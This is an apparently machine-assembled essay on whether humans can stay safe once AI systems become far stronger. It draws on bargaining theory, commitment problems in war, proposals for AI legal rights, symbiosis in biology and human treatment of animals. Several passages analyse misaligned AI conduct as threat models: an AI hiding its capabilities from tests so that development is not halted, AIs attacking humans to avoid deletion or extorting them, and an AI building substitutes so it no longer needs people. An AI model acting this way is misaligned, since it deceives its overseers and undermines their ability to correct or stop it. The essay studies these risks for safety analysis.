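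Being able to negotiate would help people less than it seems. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that a negotiated peace between AIs and people could amount to extortion. AIs that didn't care about people would gain by agreeing among themselves to take everything people own. People could offer them something to avoid a fight, and both sides would prefer that to fighting. But the terms would get worse as the AIs stood to lose less by fighting and people had less to offer. Byrnes imagines a final offer in which people are "allowed to die painlessly if they don't resist", which would still be better for both sides than a war.

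Barnett answered that such extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much value overall. He expected people to get at least a comfortable retirement, though he said he had not fully defended this view. But a larger total does not guarantee that each side gets more. Suppose the world's output is 100, all of which goes to people, and an agreement with an AI would raise it to 1,000. Without an agreement, the AI could produce 900 alone and people would have 20. An agreement would therefore add 80. If the two sides split that 80 equally, the AI gets 940 and people get 60, which is 40% less than they had before the AI.

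Barnett's main proposal is to give AIs legal rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they can pursue their goals openly. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk being switched off. This argument is reasonable while people can still switch the AI off. Later, as Mohseni points out, somebody has to enforce the contracts against an AI that would gain by breaking them, and if the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. Without an enforcer, a deal that was good for people when they signed it can soon become worthless. Byrnes notes that an AI that had just been paid to leave people alone could come back five minutes later and demand far more.

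## Promises made before the balance of power shifts

If people expect an AI to demand more once it is stronger, they may turn down a deal today that would be good for both sides. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will be able to get better ones later. The idea was developed to explain wars between states, but it applies whenever one party is gaining power relative to another and nobody can enforce their agreement.

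### Why a declining country may attack now

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides want, there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fight anyway is that the side growing stronger cannot commit to keeping the agreement once it has more power.

Suppose two countries dispute an oil field that will yield 100 this year and 100 next year, then run dry. If they fight, the winner takes the field, but the war destroys a tenth of its remaining yield. One country is in decline, with a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year.

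If the declining country attacks now, it can expect 70% of 180, which is 126, and the rising country can expect 54. Both would do better to split the oil 65 to 35 in each year. But next year the rising country could expect 81 from a war, so it would not settle for 35 and would leave the declining country at most 19. Even if the rising country gave up all of this year's oil, the declining country would end up with 119, less than the 126 it can expect from war, so it attacks.

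| | Declining country | Rising country |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 126 | 54 |
| A 65–35 split in both years | 130 | 70 |
| The best offer the rising country would keep | 119 | 81 |

One country can get 126 by fighting now, and the rising country can get 81 by fighting next year. That adds up to 207, but there is only 200 to share, so no deal can give both countries as much as they could get by fighting. If the rising country's chance of winning next year were 80% instead of 90%, the total would be 198 and a deal would be barely possible.

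Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same arithmetic lies behind several apparently different causes of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one round to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. In a version with no last round and very patient countries, the declining one attacks if

s > d / (1 − d),

where s is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the gains that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a jump of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the jump has to exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no jump is large enough.

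Fearon writes that the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising not to, but nobody would have believed the promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

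A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a damaging war that both probably wanted to avoid.

Repeated dealings do not always solve the problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat is useless to them, because whoever wrongly trusts the other will be dead before the next round. The repeated prisoner's dilemma assumes that a cheated player can still retaliate.

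### Halting AI while people still can

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems are especially likely between people and AI. AI systems become more capable as companies train them with more data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared suddenly instead of gradually. AI can also help build better AI. Countries rarely gain on each other so fast, and under Powell's condition, fast shifts in power are the ones that lead to war.

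Goldstein also points out that people and AIs would want to bargain over sources of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself would soon be dealing with a stronger one. In both cases, as with Finland, the side making the concession would be less able to resist later demands.

Goldstein also worries that people and AIs may be too different for tit for tat. Two countries can spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI might have no civilians or territory, so people would have no obvious way to retaliate in kind. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect.

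He limits the analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He says models of war no longer apply to far stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

While AI still depends on people for chips and electricity, they can stop its growth without a war, an option Germany did not have with Russia. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, people can either halt development and keep today's agreement, or continue and accept whatever terms a stronger and more independent AI will agree to. They halt if they expect those terms to be worse than today's.

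Suppose people now get 60 and the AI gets 40. If development continued, the two could produce 1,000, but the AI would be strong enough to leave people only 30. People therefore halt development, and both sides miss out on the extra output. If the AI could guarantee people 100, they would gain 40 and the AI would gain 860. Mohseni proves that once an AI can bind itself this way, people never halt development when continuing could make both sides better off.

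Making the AI care a little more about people may not help. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an AI that cares moderately about people gives them better terms today, so they have more to lose by continuing and halt wastefully in more cases than they would with an AI that didn't care about them at all. The waste disappears only when the AI is almost perfectly aligned.

In the model, humanity is one party with one switch. In practice, if a company or country halted alone, its competitors might carry on. People could therefore fail to halt even when halting would leave them all better off, which is worse for them than halting too often.

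A promise from an AI would have to hold even if the AI later became able to outthink whoever enforces it. Its terms would also reflect each side's bargaining power at the time. Mohseni concludes that people should build any binding arrangement while they can still call a halt. That leaves open who would enforce the arrangement after they lose that ability.

### Contracts and property for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026), gives a more detailed legal version of Matthew Barnett's idea of letting AIs own property and make contracts. It starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to use that power, and the AI has good reason to resist. The paper models this as a game in which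 each side can leave the other alone or attack it, meaning try to disable it permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each attacks the other, even though both would get three times as much from peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does not deter it, because it already expects the worst humans could do to it.

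An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted, while still making them work for people. For this to keep the peace, the AI must get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000, and dividing that amount can satisfy both conditions. Dividing 3,999 could not, and nobody knows the real payoffs that precisely.

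The AI would also have to believe the promise. Respecting such a right requires people to give something up for as long as they respect it, so the AI would expect them to eventually break the promise. Here people are the ones who cannot commit themselves, and their fear of a stronger AI in future makes their promise even less believable.

Salib and Goldstein prefer the right to trade because a trade leaves both sides better off. People might give an AI computing power, for example, in return for a cure for a cancer. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, but it could not enforce an agreement between humanity and AI not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue.

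Many small trades could still make an attack unattractive. Suppose peace allows trade worth 300 a year to each side, on top of the 3,000 that peace is already worth, and each side values each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's. The trade is then worth 3,000 in total, so peace is worth 6,000 and a surprise attack only 5,000. If trade brings the AI only 100 a year, peace is worth 4,000 and the AI attacks. The break-even point is 200 a year. Even above that, a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack, so each side has to trust that the other also sees the value of peace.

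Rights to hold money and make contracts would also give an AI something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines, as they deter companies.

All this relies on human courts and police that can still restrain the AI. Salib and Goldstein say they are interested in AIs of moderate power. They set aside any that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They expect comparative advantage to keep humans useful to AIs for a long time, but people's work can become worth less than the land and energy they live on well before it becomes worthless.

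Trade could also make the balance of power shift sooner, since an AI paid in computing power could use it to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading makes this less dangerous than it looks. That seems right only as long as the AI expects to gain more from future trade than it could take with the added computing power.

### Law without shared values

According to Mohseni's summary, the economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 post, *Prefer law to values*, that having a law all parties accept matters more than sharing values, and that people could then live on retirement income from what they own.

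Something like this already works among people. The rest of society could together overpower anyone who lives alone and take her house, but she feels safe because the law protects her. A pensioner with savings can also live well without doing any work that others need.

But the pensioner's neighbors have reasons to keep that law. They expect to grow old, they have parents, and if the government seized one group's savings, they would worry about their own. AIs might have a similar reason if they relied on the same property law to settle disputes with each other, because an AI that saw humans lose their land might worry that it would be next. However, AIs could easily tell humans from AIs, so they could take from humans alone and keep the law for themselves, much as governments have broken treaties with weaker peoples while honoring contracts at home.

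Laws could fail to protect people even if every AI obeyed them. Suppose people and AIs each own half of the world's wealth, and people's investments grow by 5% a year while the AIs' grow by 8%. After 50 years people would be more than eleven times as rich, but they would own only about a fifth of the total. If the price of land rose in line with total wealth, they could afford only about 40% as much land as before. People could narrow the gap by hiring AIs to manage their money, as pensioners now hire fund managers, provided the AIs gave them returns as high as their own.

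Like a contract, a law needs an enforcer if it is to remain binding after people have lost their leverage. Mohseni's worry about relying on another AI as the enforcer applies here too. The alternative he considers is a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Either way, the AI's values would still matter under shared law.

### Reputation with other AIs

An AI might keep its promises to people because other AIs were watching. If it needed those AIs as partners, it could lose more from a reputation for cheating than it would gain by taking people's property. Hobbes made much the same argument in his reply to the Foole. Both arguments work only if the others find out about the cheating and the cheat still needs them.

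For reputation to deter an AI from breaking its promises to humans, observers must also take the betrayal as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. Fearon mentions that reputations form when a party repeatedly faces sufficiently similar situations. A man who tricks his dog into the bath is no less likely to get a loan, because the lender does not expect to be treated like the dog. Other AIs might likewise not expect an AI that broke a promise to humans to cheat them, particularly if they could punish it and humans could not.

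Barnett hopes that AIs would protect the weak because newer systems might one day overtake them. But the newer systems would gain by rewarding an AI's good record only if someone was going to judge them in turn. The last and strongest AI would have no such reason. If earlier AIs could foresee this, they could lose their reason to cooperate too, as players do in a game with a known last round.

Reputation can also help the weak. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose in order to show that they are hard to subjugate. People might likewise resist an early AI, even if resisting did them great harm, to deter later ones. This would work only if people survived and could still hurt the later AIs.

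### Limiting the gap itself

Another approach is to keep the shift in power small enough that nobody needs such promises. Fearon observes that a rising state sometimes has reason to limit its own strength, because doing so may avoid an attack. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. For AI, Goldstein suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI.

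AI companies, or the governments that regulate them, could agree on a limit to how capable AI may be and raise it only after the companies show they have adequate safeguards for the next step.

Enforcing a limit on AI abilities requires measuring them, which Goldstein notes is notoriously hard. For example, it is hard to infer an AI's chance of winning a conflict from its score on a multiple-choice test. Perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, is easy to calculate but misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could get around a limit on perplexity by using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and can make it more capable without improving its text predictions.

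Companies would not be the only ones with a reason to cheat. In Mohseni's model, an AI that expects people to halt it if they learn how capable it is will hide its ability whenever hiding costs less than

(1 − η)V,

where V is what it gains if development continues and η is the chance that a test catches it. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 30% of attempts, it will hide at any cost below 70. An AI that cares about people may do the same if it also values continuing, so hiding would not prove bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against making the decision to halt depend on capability alone.

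Still, a limit of this kind has one advantage over the other arrangements in that it does not have to bind a stronger party. The companies that would keep it are rough equals, and so are the larger governments that might enforce it. Each can watch the others and stop keeping the limit if they cheat. Reciprocity works best under these conditions, as long as the parties can detect cheating in time.

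What such a limit could achieve depends on where it stops. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which power shifts gradually as one state gains territory from another. The two never fight, because the rising state demands only a little more each time, always leaving its neighbor just short of wanting a war. If the shift in the oil example had come in small steps over many years, the declining country might have ended up with as little as 9 a year and never had a good moment to attack. If limits on AI kept rising, people could lose ground in the same way, unless the safeguards required at each step would still work once people could no longer halt or punish the AI.

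## Very unequal partnerships in nature and what enforces them

Humans have not yet lived with an AI far more powerful than they are, but plants, animals and microbes have lived in very unequal partnerships for hundreds of millions of years. Corals keep algae inside their bodies, peas feed bacteria in their roots, and nearly every complex cell contains the descendants of a bacterium that once lived on its own. As far as anyone knows, none of these organisms cares about its partner or can make a promise, so something else must hold the partnerships together.

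A symbiosis is a relationship in which different species live closely together. It is parasitism if one side gains and the other loses, and mutualism if both gain. *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness* (Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues, 2024) defines a gain as higher fitness in the partnership than when living free, which is close to the no-interaction baseline. Fitness mostly means success in surviving and reproducing, so a partner could be half-starved and still count as gaining if it left more descendants.

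Biologists also write that plants "sanction" bacteria and that bacteria "cheat", though neither makes decisions. A pea plant that fed sugar to useless bacteria would leave fewer seeds than one that didn't, so over many generations natural selection favored peas whose roots responded differently to useful and useless bacteria.

"Stronger" means something different in each of these partnerships.

| Partnership | Which side is stronger | What that side gets |
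|---|---|---|
| Peas or soybeans and root bacteria | The plant, which controls the bacteria's food supply | Nitrogen |
| Reef fish and cleaner fish | The reef fish is often much larger, but only the cleaner can cheat | Removal of parasites |
| Corals and algae | The coral, which encloses the algae and limits their nitrogen | Food made from sunlight |
| Insects and inherited bacteria | The insect, since many of the bacteria can no longer live elsewhere | Nutrients missing from its diet |
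| Complex cells and mitochondria | The cell, which makes most of the mitochondria's proteins | Energy and other essentials |

Tit for tat explains little about very unequal partnerships in nature, so other mechanisms must enforce them. In *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) report the biologist Steven Frank's objection that strategies like tit for tat require partners to recognize each other and remember what happened last time.

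### Sanctions: bacteria in the roots of peas and soybeans

Plants cannot use the nitrogen in air, but legumes such as peas, soybeans and clover host soil bacteria called rhizobia, which convert it into ammonia that the plants can use. This process, called nitrogen fixation, takes a lot of energy. The bacteria live in small swellings on the roots called nodules, where the plant supplies them with carbon compounds. One plant usually hosts several strains, so a strain that fixed little nitrogen could live off the plant while the others kept the plant healthy.

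Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, tested what happens to bacteria that stop supplying their host plant with nitrogen. They replaced the air around soybean nodules with argon and oxygen, leaving the bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. This cut fixation to 1% of its normal level, according to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*. Whether they treated whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules, the bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. The plants may have caused this drop by letting less oxygen into the nodules. The treated and untreated bacteria belonged to the same strain, so a genetic difference could not explain the result.

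Peas apparently can't reduce waste by keeping useless bacteria out of their nodules. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) disabled one gene that a good strain needs for nitrogen fixation, then gave peas the original and disabled strains in various proportions. The disabled strain's share of the nodules roughly matched its share of the bacteria, but its nodules grew to only about 0.5 square millimeters, compared with 1.2 for the working ones. Bacteria start fixing nitrogen only once they are established inside a nodule, so a plant can't respond to their performance until then.

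Peas do not apply a fixed standard either. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential of infecting rhizobia*, used three nearly identical strains of rhizobia, two of which fixed only about 67% and 43% as much nitrogen as the normal one. They measured the nodules after 28 days, taking a small nodule as a sign that the plant had cut the nodule's carbon supply.

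| Strain in the nodule | Sharing the plant with the 43% strain | Sharing with the 67% strain | Sharing with the normal strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Usual size | Usual size | Usual size |
| 67% | Usual size | Usual size | Smaller |
| 43% | Usual size | Smaller | Smaller |

A mediocre strain therefore got its usual supply until a better one was available. The two strains didn't have to be close together. When Underwood and Poole spread one pea's roots across two pots and put a different strain in each, the poorer nodules were as small as when both strains shared the pots.

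The poorer strain largely escaped sanctions when it occupied most of the nodules. Underwood and Poole think the few good nodules could not have met the plant's need for nitrogen. The bacteria had leverage because the plant had nothing to replace them with, even though they had not coordinated.

Bacteria might also escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a better strain. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas treated both strains in a mixed nodule alike but gave the whole nodule fewer resources. The poor strain therefore gained little from sharing, and the good strain did worse.

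Sanctions clearly save the plant resources, but it is less certain that they always keep bad bacteria rare. Lepetit and Brouquisse (2023), in *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand*, cite reports that some mutants unable to fix nitrogen reproduced in nodules as well as normal bacteria. Timing may matter, because in earlier pea experiments that Underwood and colleagues describe, sanctioned nodules had about as many living bacteria as other nodules after 28 days but far fewer after 56.

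Other plants sanction insects. Yucca moths and fig wasps pollinate flowers but also lay eggs in them, and their larvae eat some of the seeds. Westhoek and colleagues note that the plants tend to drop flowers that contain too many eggs or too little pollen, which kills the larvae inside.

In all these cases the stronger partner disciplines the weaker one. In Frank's models, too, individuals with plenty of resources invest heavily in policing and those with few invest nothing. The plant also deals with many bacteria at once, and *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) presents a model in which the side with fewer members tends to get more of the gains. The plant keeps feeding the bacteria because it needs nitrogen. People who hope that sanctions will protect them from a stronger AI are hoping that the weaker partner can discipline the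 stronger one, because they would be in the position of the bacteria.

### Partner choice: the customers of cleaner fish

Cleaner fish are small fish that pick parasites off larger ones, which biologists call clients. Cleaners would rather eat the protective mucus on a client's skin, and biting it counts as cheating. The client jolts when bitten but cannot cheat in return.

When a cleaner bites a client, the client's response depends on whether it can reach other cleaners. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, explain that clients able to reach several cleaners typically swim off after a bite and may go elsewhere next time. A resident client can reach only one cleaner, so it typically chases that cleaner instead. The first response is partner choice and the second is closer to a sanction. The student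 players' responses also depended on whether they could replace their partners.

Pessina and colleagues modeled a single visit, after which the two fish never meet again or at least don't remember each other. Let k be how badly the client needs cleaning at the start. As the cleaner removes parasites, the benefit of staying for another moment falls, and at time t it is k − t. If x is how much the cleaner is exploiting the client at that moment, the client stays only while

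k − t > x.

Suppose k is 0.8. At t = 0.2 the client will tolerate any exploitation below 0.6, but at t = 0.7 it will leave if exploitation reaches 0.1. The cleaner does not know k, but it does best by biting less as the visit goes on. People playing games with a known last round, by contrast, cooperate less toward the end.

The fish behaved as the model predicts. The researchers filmed cleaners on a reef in Moorea and timed the first two client jolts in 88 visits with at least two. In the laboratory, they offered 24 cleaners a plate of prawn and a flake mixture that cleaners like less. The experimenter could take the plate away if a cleaner ate prawn. In both settings, cleaners held back more after the first bite than before it. Even a species that roams over large areas, whose clients cannot easily avoid a particular cleaner, did this.

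So the threat of leaving can restrain a partner even without any future dealings, if the visit involves many small decisions. But it protects those who need help least, because a client covered in parasites stays after bites that would drive a healthier one away, just as a person with no savings will put up with a worse employer. The threat also works only because the cleaner still wants to feed on the client.

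### Shared fate: partners that inherit each other

Many insects live on food, such as plant sap, that lacks an essential nutrient, and they carry bacteria that make the nutrient for them. A mother passes the bacteria to her young through her eggs. If this is the only way the bacteria can spread, a strain that stops its host from breeding also ends its own line. Natural selection then favors bacteria that help the host, or at least do it little harm.

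This may be one reason why harmful partners can become helpful ones. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 kinds of beneficial bacteria that live with hosts. The ancestors of 32 probably began as parasites and those of nine as mutualists, while one case was unclear. Inheritance isn't essential to a helpful partnership, since rhizobia enter each new pea plant from the soil, and the bobtail squid's glowing bacteria also come from outside.

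Sharing a host's fate can keep a partnership going for a very long time. One group of bacteria has lived inside cicadas and their relatives for about 300 million years. But the bacteria deteriorate genetically. Choi, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects* that only a few bacteria pass from mother to offspring, so harmful mutations accumulate by chance, and genes they no longer need inside the host disappear. The genomes of these cicada bacteria are now less than 5% as long as a free-living relative's. Choi and colleagues studied scale insects, which have acquired long-term partners from one large group of bacteria at least ten times. Over time, most such partners die out, are replaced by another microbe or, occasionally, become something like part of the host's own cells.

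People and an AI might also share some fate, such as if both would lose everything in a nuclear war. That would give the AI a reason to prevent the war, but not to share what it has with people once the danger has passed. The tie works in insects because the bacteria reach each new generation through the host's own offspring. A tie that close would be hard to arrange between people and an AI that could copy itself without them.

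### Capture: when the host controls reproduction

Corals get most of what their algae produce without having to let the algae multiply freely. Free-living algae of the kind that corals host double about every three days, but inside a coral they take 70 to 100 days. Sørensen and colleagues report that the algae give the coral about 95% of what they make by photosynthesis, and that the coral keeps them short of nitrogen. The coral has engulfed the algae and surrounds them with a membrane it controls.

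*Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, hosts green algae but can live without them, so biologists can measure how the partnership affects each side's growth. In bright light, hosts with algae grow faster than hosts without, but in the dark they grow more slowly. The algae grow faster on their own at every light level. The host keeps the most algae in dim light and fewer in bright light or darkness, which according to one model minimizes the nitrogen it supplies for each unit of carbon it receives. If darkness or a chemical stops photosynthesis for long enough, the host digests or expels the algae.

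Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann of how such an arrangement could begin even if the algae do better outside. In the model, free-living "victims" have to use resources to defend themselves against capture. Suppose an alga would leave ten descendants in a pond with no hosts. In a pond full of hosts, it would leave only four because defending itself takes so many resources, but it would leave five if it lived inside a host. Selection then favors algae that stay inside, and once hosts pass the algae on to their own offspring, escape becomes much harder.

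Sørensen and colleagues count the result as mutualism because, in a pond that contains hosts, the alga does better inside a host than outside. But it leaves only half as many descendants as it would in a pond without hosts. Living inside a host protects the alga from a harm that hosts themselves cause, much as paying a gang protects a shopkeeper from that gang.

Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, are an older and more complete case of capture. Their ancestor was a free-living bacterium. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, estimate that 1,000 to 3,000 of its genes disappeared or moved into the host's genome as it became part of the cell. The host now makes more than 95% of the proteins in mitochondria, according to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import into an exogenous mitochondrion-related organelle*.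 A mitochondrion cannot leave the cell, and it can't grow or divide without the cell's supplies.

### Does the weaker partner benefit?

It may be impossible to say whether mitochondria are better off living inside other cells. They exist in almost every animal, plant and fungus, so they have been hugely successful in numbers, much as chickens have. But there are no free-living mitochondria to compare them with.

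Hoang and colleagues searched for studies of symbionts that benefit their hosts, or at least do no obvious harm, and found 11 that measured the symbionts' fitness both with and without a host. Across the 20 comparisons in these studies, living with a host made no significant difference to the symbionts' fitness on average (p = 0.531).

Hosts may still have an effect. With only 20 widely varying comparisons, large benefits in some species could cancel large losses in others. Symbionts that can't live alone also can't be tested this way, because there are no free-living ones to measure. And growth rate, a common measure, misses some possible benefits. An alga inside a host grows slowly but may be safer from viruses or strong sunlight. Still, the best available test did not confirm the usual assumption that symbionts gain food and shelter.

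Some weaker partners probably do benefit. Underwood and colleagues cite evidence that soil contains more rhizobia where clover grows. A rhizobium that enters a root can multiply there, and some of its descendants probably return to the soil when the nodule dies. Coral algae seem to fare worse, and their host has more control over whether they multiply.

An unequal partnership can last for millions of years without being good for the weaker side. We could therefore learn little about how well people were doing just from how long they had lived peacefully with a powerful AI.

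### When the stronger partner no longer needs the weaker

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals such as chinchillas, has no mitochondria, though its distant ancestors had them. Where oxygen is scarce, mitochondria often shrink and stop producing energy in the usual way, but cells keep them because they still do something essential, usually making iron-sulfur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to work.

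The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired genes from other microbes that gave them a different way to make these clusters. A close relative has the same replacement genes and still has a mitochondrion-like structure, which suggests that the ancestors gained the genes before they lost the mitochondrion. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (2023), Novák, Treitli and colleagues found no sign of mitochondria in two related species either, and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago.

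Biologists had found no other case of a complex cell losing its mitochondria completely. The parasite that causes amoebic dysentery comes close. Its shrunken mitochondria produce neither energy nor iron-sulfur clusters, but they probably make sulfur compounds that the parasite needs to form protective cysts. That one remaining job seems to have been enough for the parasite to keep them. This gives some support to Katja Grace's hope that people could remain useful to AI for niche tasks, though these mitochondria are also tiny remnants of what they were.

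Partners can also lose their place to a rival. The saw-toothed grain beetle carries an ancient bacterium that helps it build a hard, dark shell. Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, injected female beetles with a different bacterium, *Sodalis*. It spread through their bodies, and infected mothers passed it to their young with 93.75% efficiency. Two of the 12 infected offspring examined had already lost the old partner. By the third generation of offspring, all six infected beetles examined had lost it, while the uninfected beetles kept theirs.

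The beetles gained nothing from the exchange. About 80% of uninfected beetles survived for 80 days, compared with almost none of those injected with *Sodalis*, and the infected beetles also had fewer young. After millions of years of protection, the old partner's small genome gave it few means of responding to a rival, and its gene activity barely changed when *Sodalis* arrived. *Sodalis* was inherited from the first generation, which tied its fate to its host's, but it was still harmful, so inheritance takes time to make a partner safe, if it ever does.

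Clover is the clearest case of a stronger partner gaining an alternative. At a research station in Michigan, scientists have fertilized six plots with nitrogen since 1989 and left six neighboring plots unfertilized. Fertilizer makes it easier for clover to get nitrogen without feeding bacteria. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown between legumes and rhizobia* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a greenhouse experiment that used soil from both sets of plots, taken after 33 years, to supply bacteria to clover seedlings. The seedlings received no fertilizer, so they had to rely on the bacteria for nitrogen.

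Seedlings with bacteria from the fertilized plots grew 55% less. Clover's main partner was about a third as common in that soil, and a set of genes that makes rhizobia poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules. Bedwell and colleagues conclude that rarer partners and worse partners each explained roughly half of the lost benefit. The split is very rough. Their estimates were 0.44 and 0.25 standard deviations of plant growth, and they could not tell from the data whether one was really larger.

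One possibility Bedwell and colleagues list is that fertilized clover stopped sanctioning bad bacteria, which then took over. Alternatively, grasses that make better use of fertilizer may have crowded out the clover, or other soil bacteria may have crowded out its partners. Whatever the cause, the damage remained after the fertilizer was gone. A stronger party that neglects its partners because it has an alternative may be unable to get them back if the alternative fails. That would give a cautious AI some reason to keep people capable as long as it doubted that it could manage alone.

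### Dependence, control and deliberate choice

None of these partnerships relies on the partners being equal, and corals and algae, like peas and bacteria, are far from it. The stronger partner keeps supplying the weaker one as long as it depends on what the weaker one makes, and it often controls how much the weaker partner gets or whether the weaker partner can reproduce. This fits Mohseni's view that independence matters more than capability.

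These examples could make dependence look safer than it is, however. Biologists mostly see the partnerships that lasted, because the ones that collapsed early left little trace. More importantly, natural selection cannot plan. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had to acquire by accident the genes that let them live without mitochondria, and each change had to be survivable when it happened. That is probably a large part of why organisms so rarely lose their mitochondria.

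An AI could do the same thing on purpose. It could list the jobs that people still did for it, work out a substitute for each and accept years of losses while it built them, as the patient AI did when it replaced the zinc miners. The kind of dependence that evolution left in place for hundreds of millions of years might then last only until the substitutes were ready.

Deliberate choice can also help the weaker party. Natural selection favors supporting a partner only if the partner's help adds more offspring than the support takes away, but someone who can choose may keep a partner for other reasons. Americans, for example, kept horses for recreation after tractors replaced them for plowing.

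## How humans treat livestock, pets, wild animals and pests

Some AI researchers expect a much stronger AI to treat people the way people treat animals. People have had far more power than other large animals for thousands of years, and unlike natural selection, they can choose how to use it. They treat animals in very different ways, depending mainly on what they want from them.

| Animals | What people get | What the animals get | Who decides |
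|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock | Meat, milk, eggs and leather | Food, shelter and usually a short life | Farmers and the companies that buy from them |
| Pets | Company | Food, medical care and often affection | Their owners |
| Wild animals | Often nothing anyone would pay for | Whatever land and water people leave them | Landowners, hunters and governments |
| Pests | Damage | Traps and poison | Whoever suffers the damage |

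Rabbits can fall into any of these four categories. People farm them for meat, keep them as pets, watch them in national parks and, in Australia, have infected them with a deadly virus to protect pasture. Rabbits are just as intelligent and as able to suffer in each case.

### Livestock

People domesticated sheep, goats, pigs and cattle roughly 10,000 years ago, breeding them over many generations for useful traits. Farmers now decide which animals breed, what they eat and when they die.

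People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, almost 11 per person, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The number grew by 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. These figures leave out fish, which the UN counts by weight. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives a middle estimate of 77 billion farmed fish killed each year and cites another estimate almost twice as high.

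The world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, more than 30 times as much as all wild land mammals, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. Judged only by survival and reproduction, cattle and chickens have benefited enormously from living with people.

The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, though it warns that the figure relies on an older source with an unclear method. For the United States, Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* puts the share at 99%. Farmers typically take calves from their mothers soon after birth, and many castrate piglets without anesthetic. According to the data graphics site Voronoi, many meat chickens grow so fast that they struggle to stand by six weeks. Farmers usually slaughter them at about that age, although a chicken can live for several years.

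Like Henry Thompson's patient slave-owner, farmers look after their animals as far as it pays, since a dead chicken earns them nothing. But a farmer's profit depends on the whole barn. Suppose a barn holds 20,000 hens, each earning the farmer $2 a year. If he keeps 30,000 in the same barn, more of them fall ill and each earns him only $1.50. Every hen is worse off, but his income rises from $40,000 to $45,000. He needs the flock but not any particular hen, and the hens can't bargain as a group.

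### Pets

Pets are the best-known case of weak animals that do well because someone stronger cares about them. Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the pet industry. An owner may pay for surgery that costs far more than a new dog, while a farmer would rarely spend more on treating a sick chicken than it costs to replace it.

Owners' affection for their pets can win the animals legal protection. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, some people refused to leave because rescuers would not take their animals. The following year Congress passed a law requiring emergency planners to take account of household pets, which had no leverage of their own but belonged to people who could vote.

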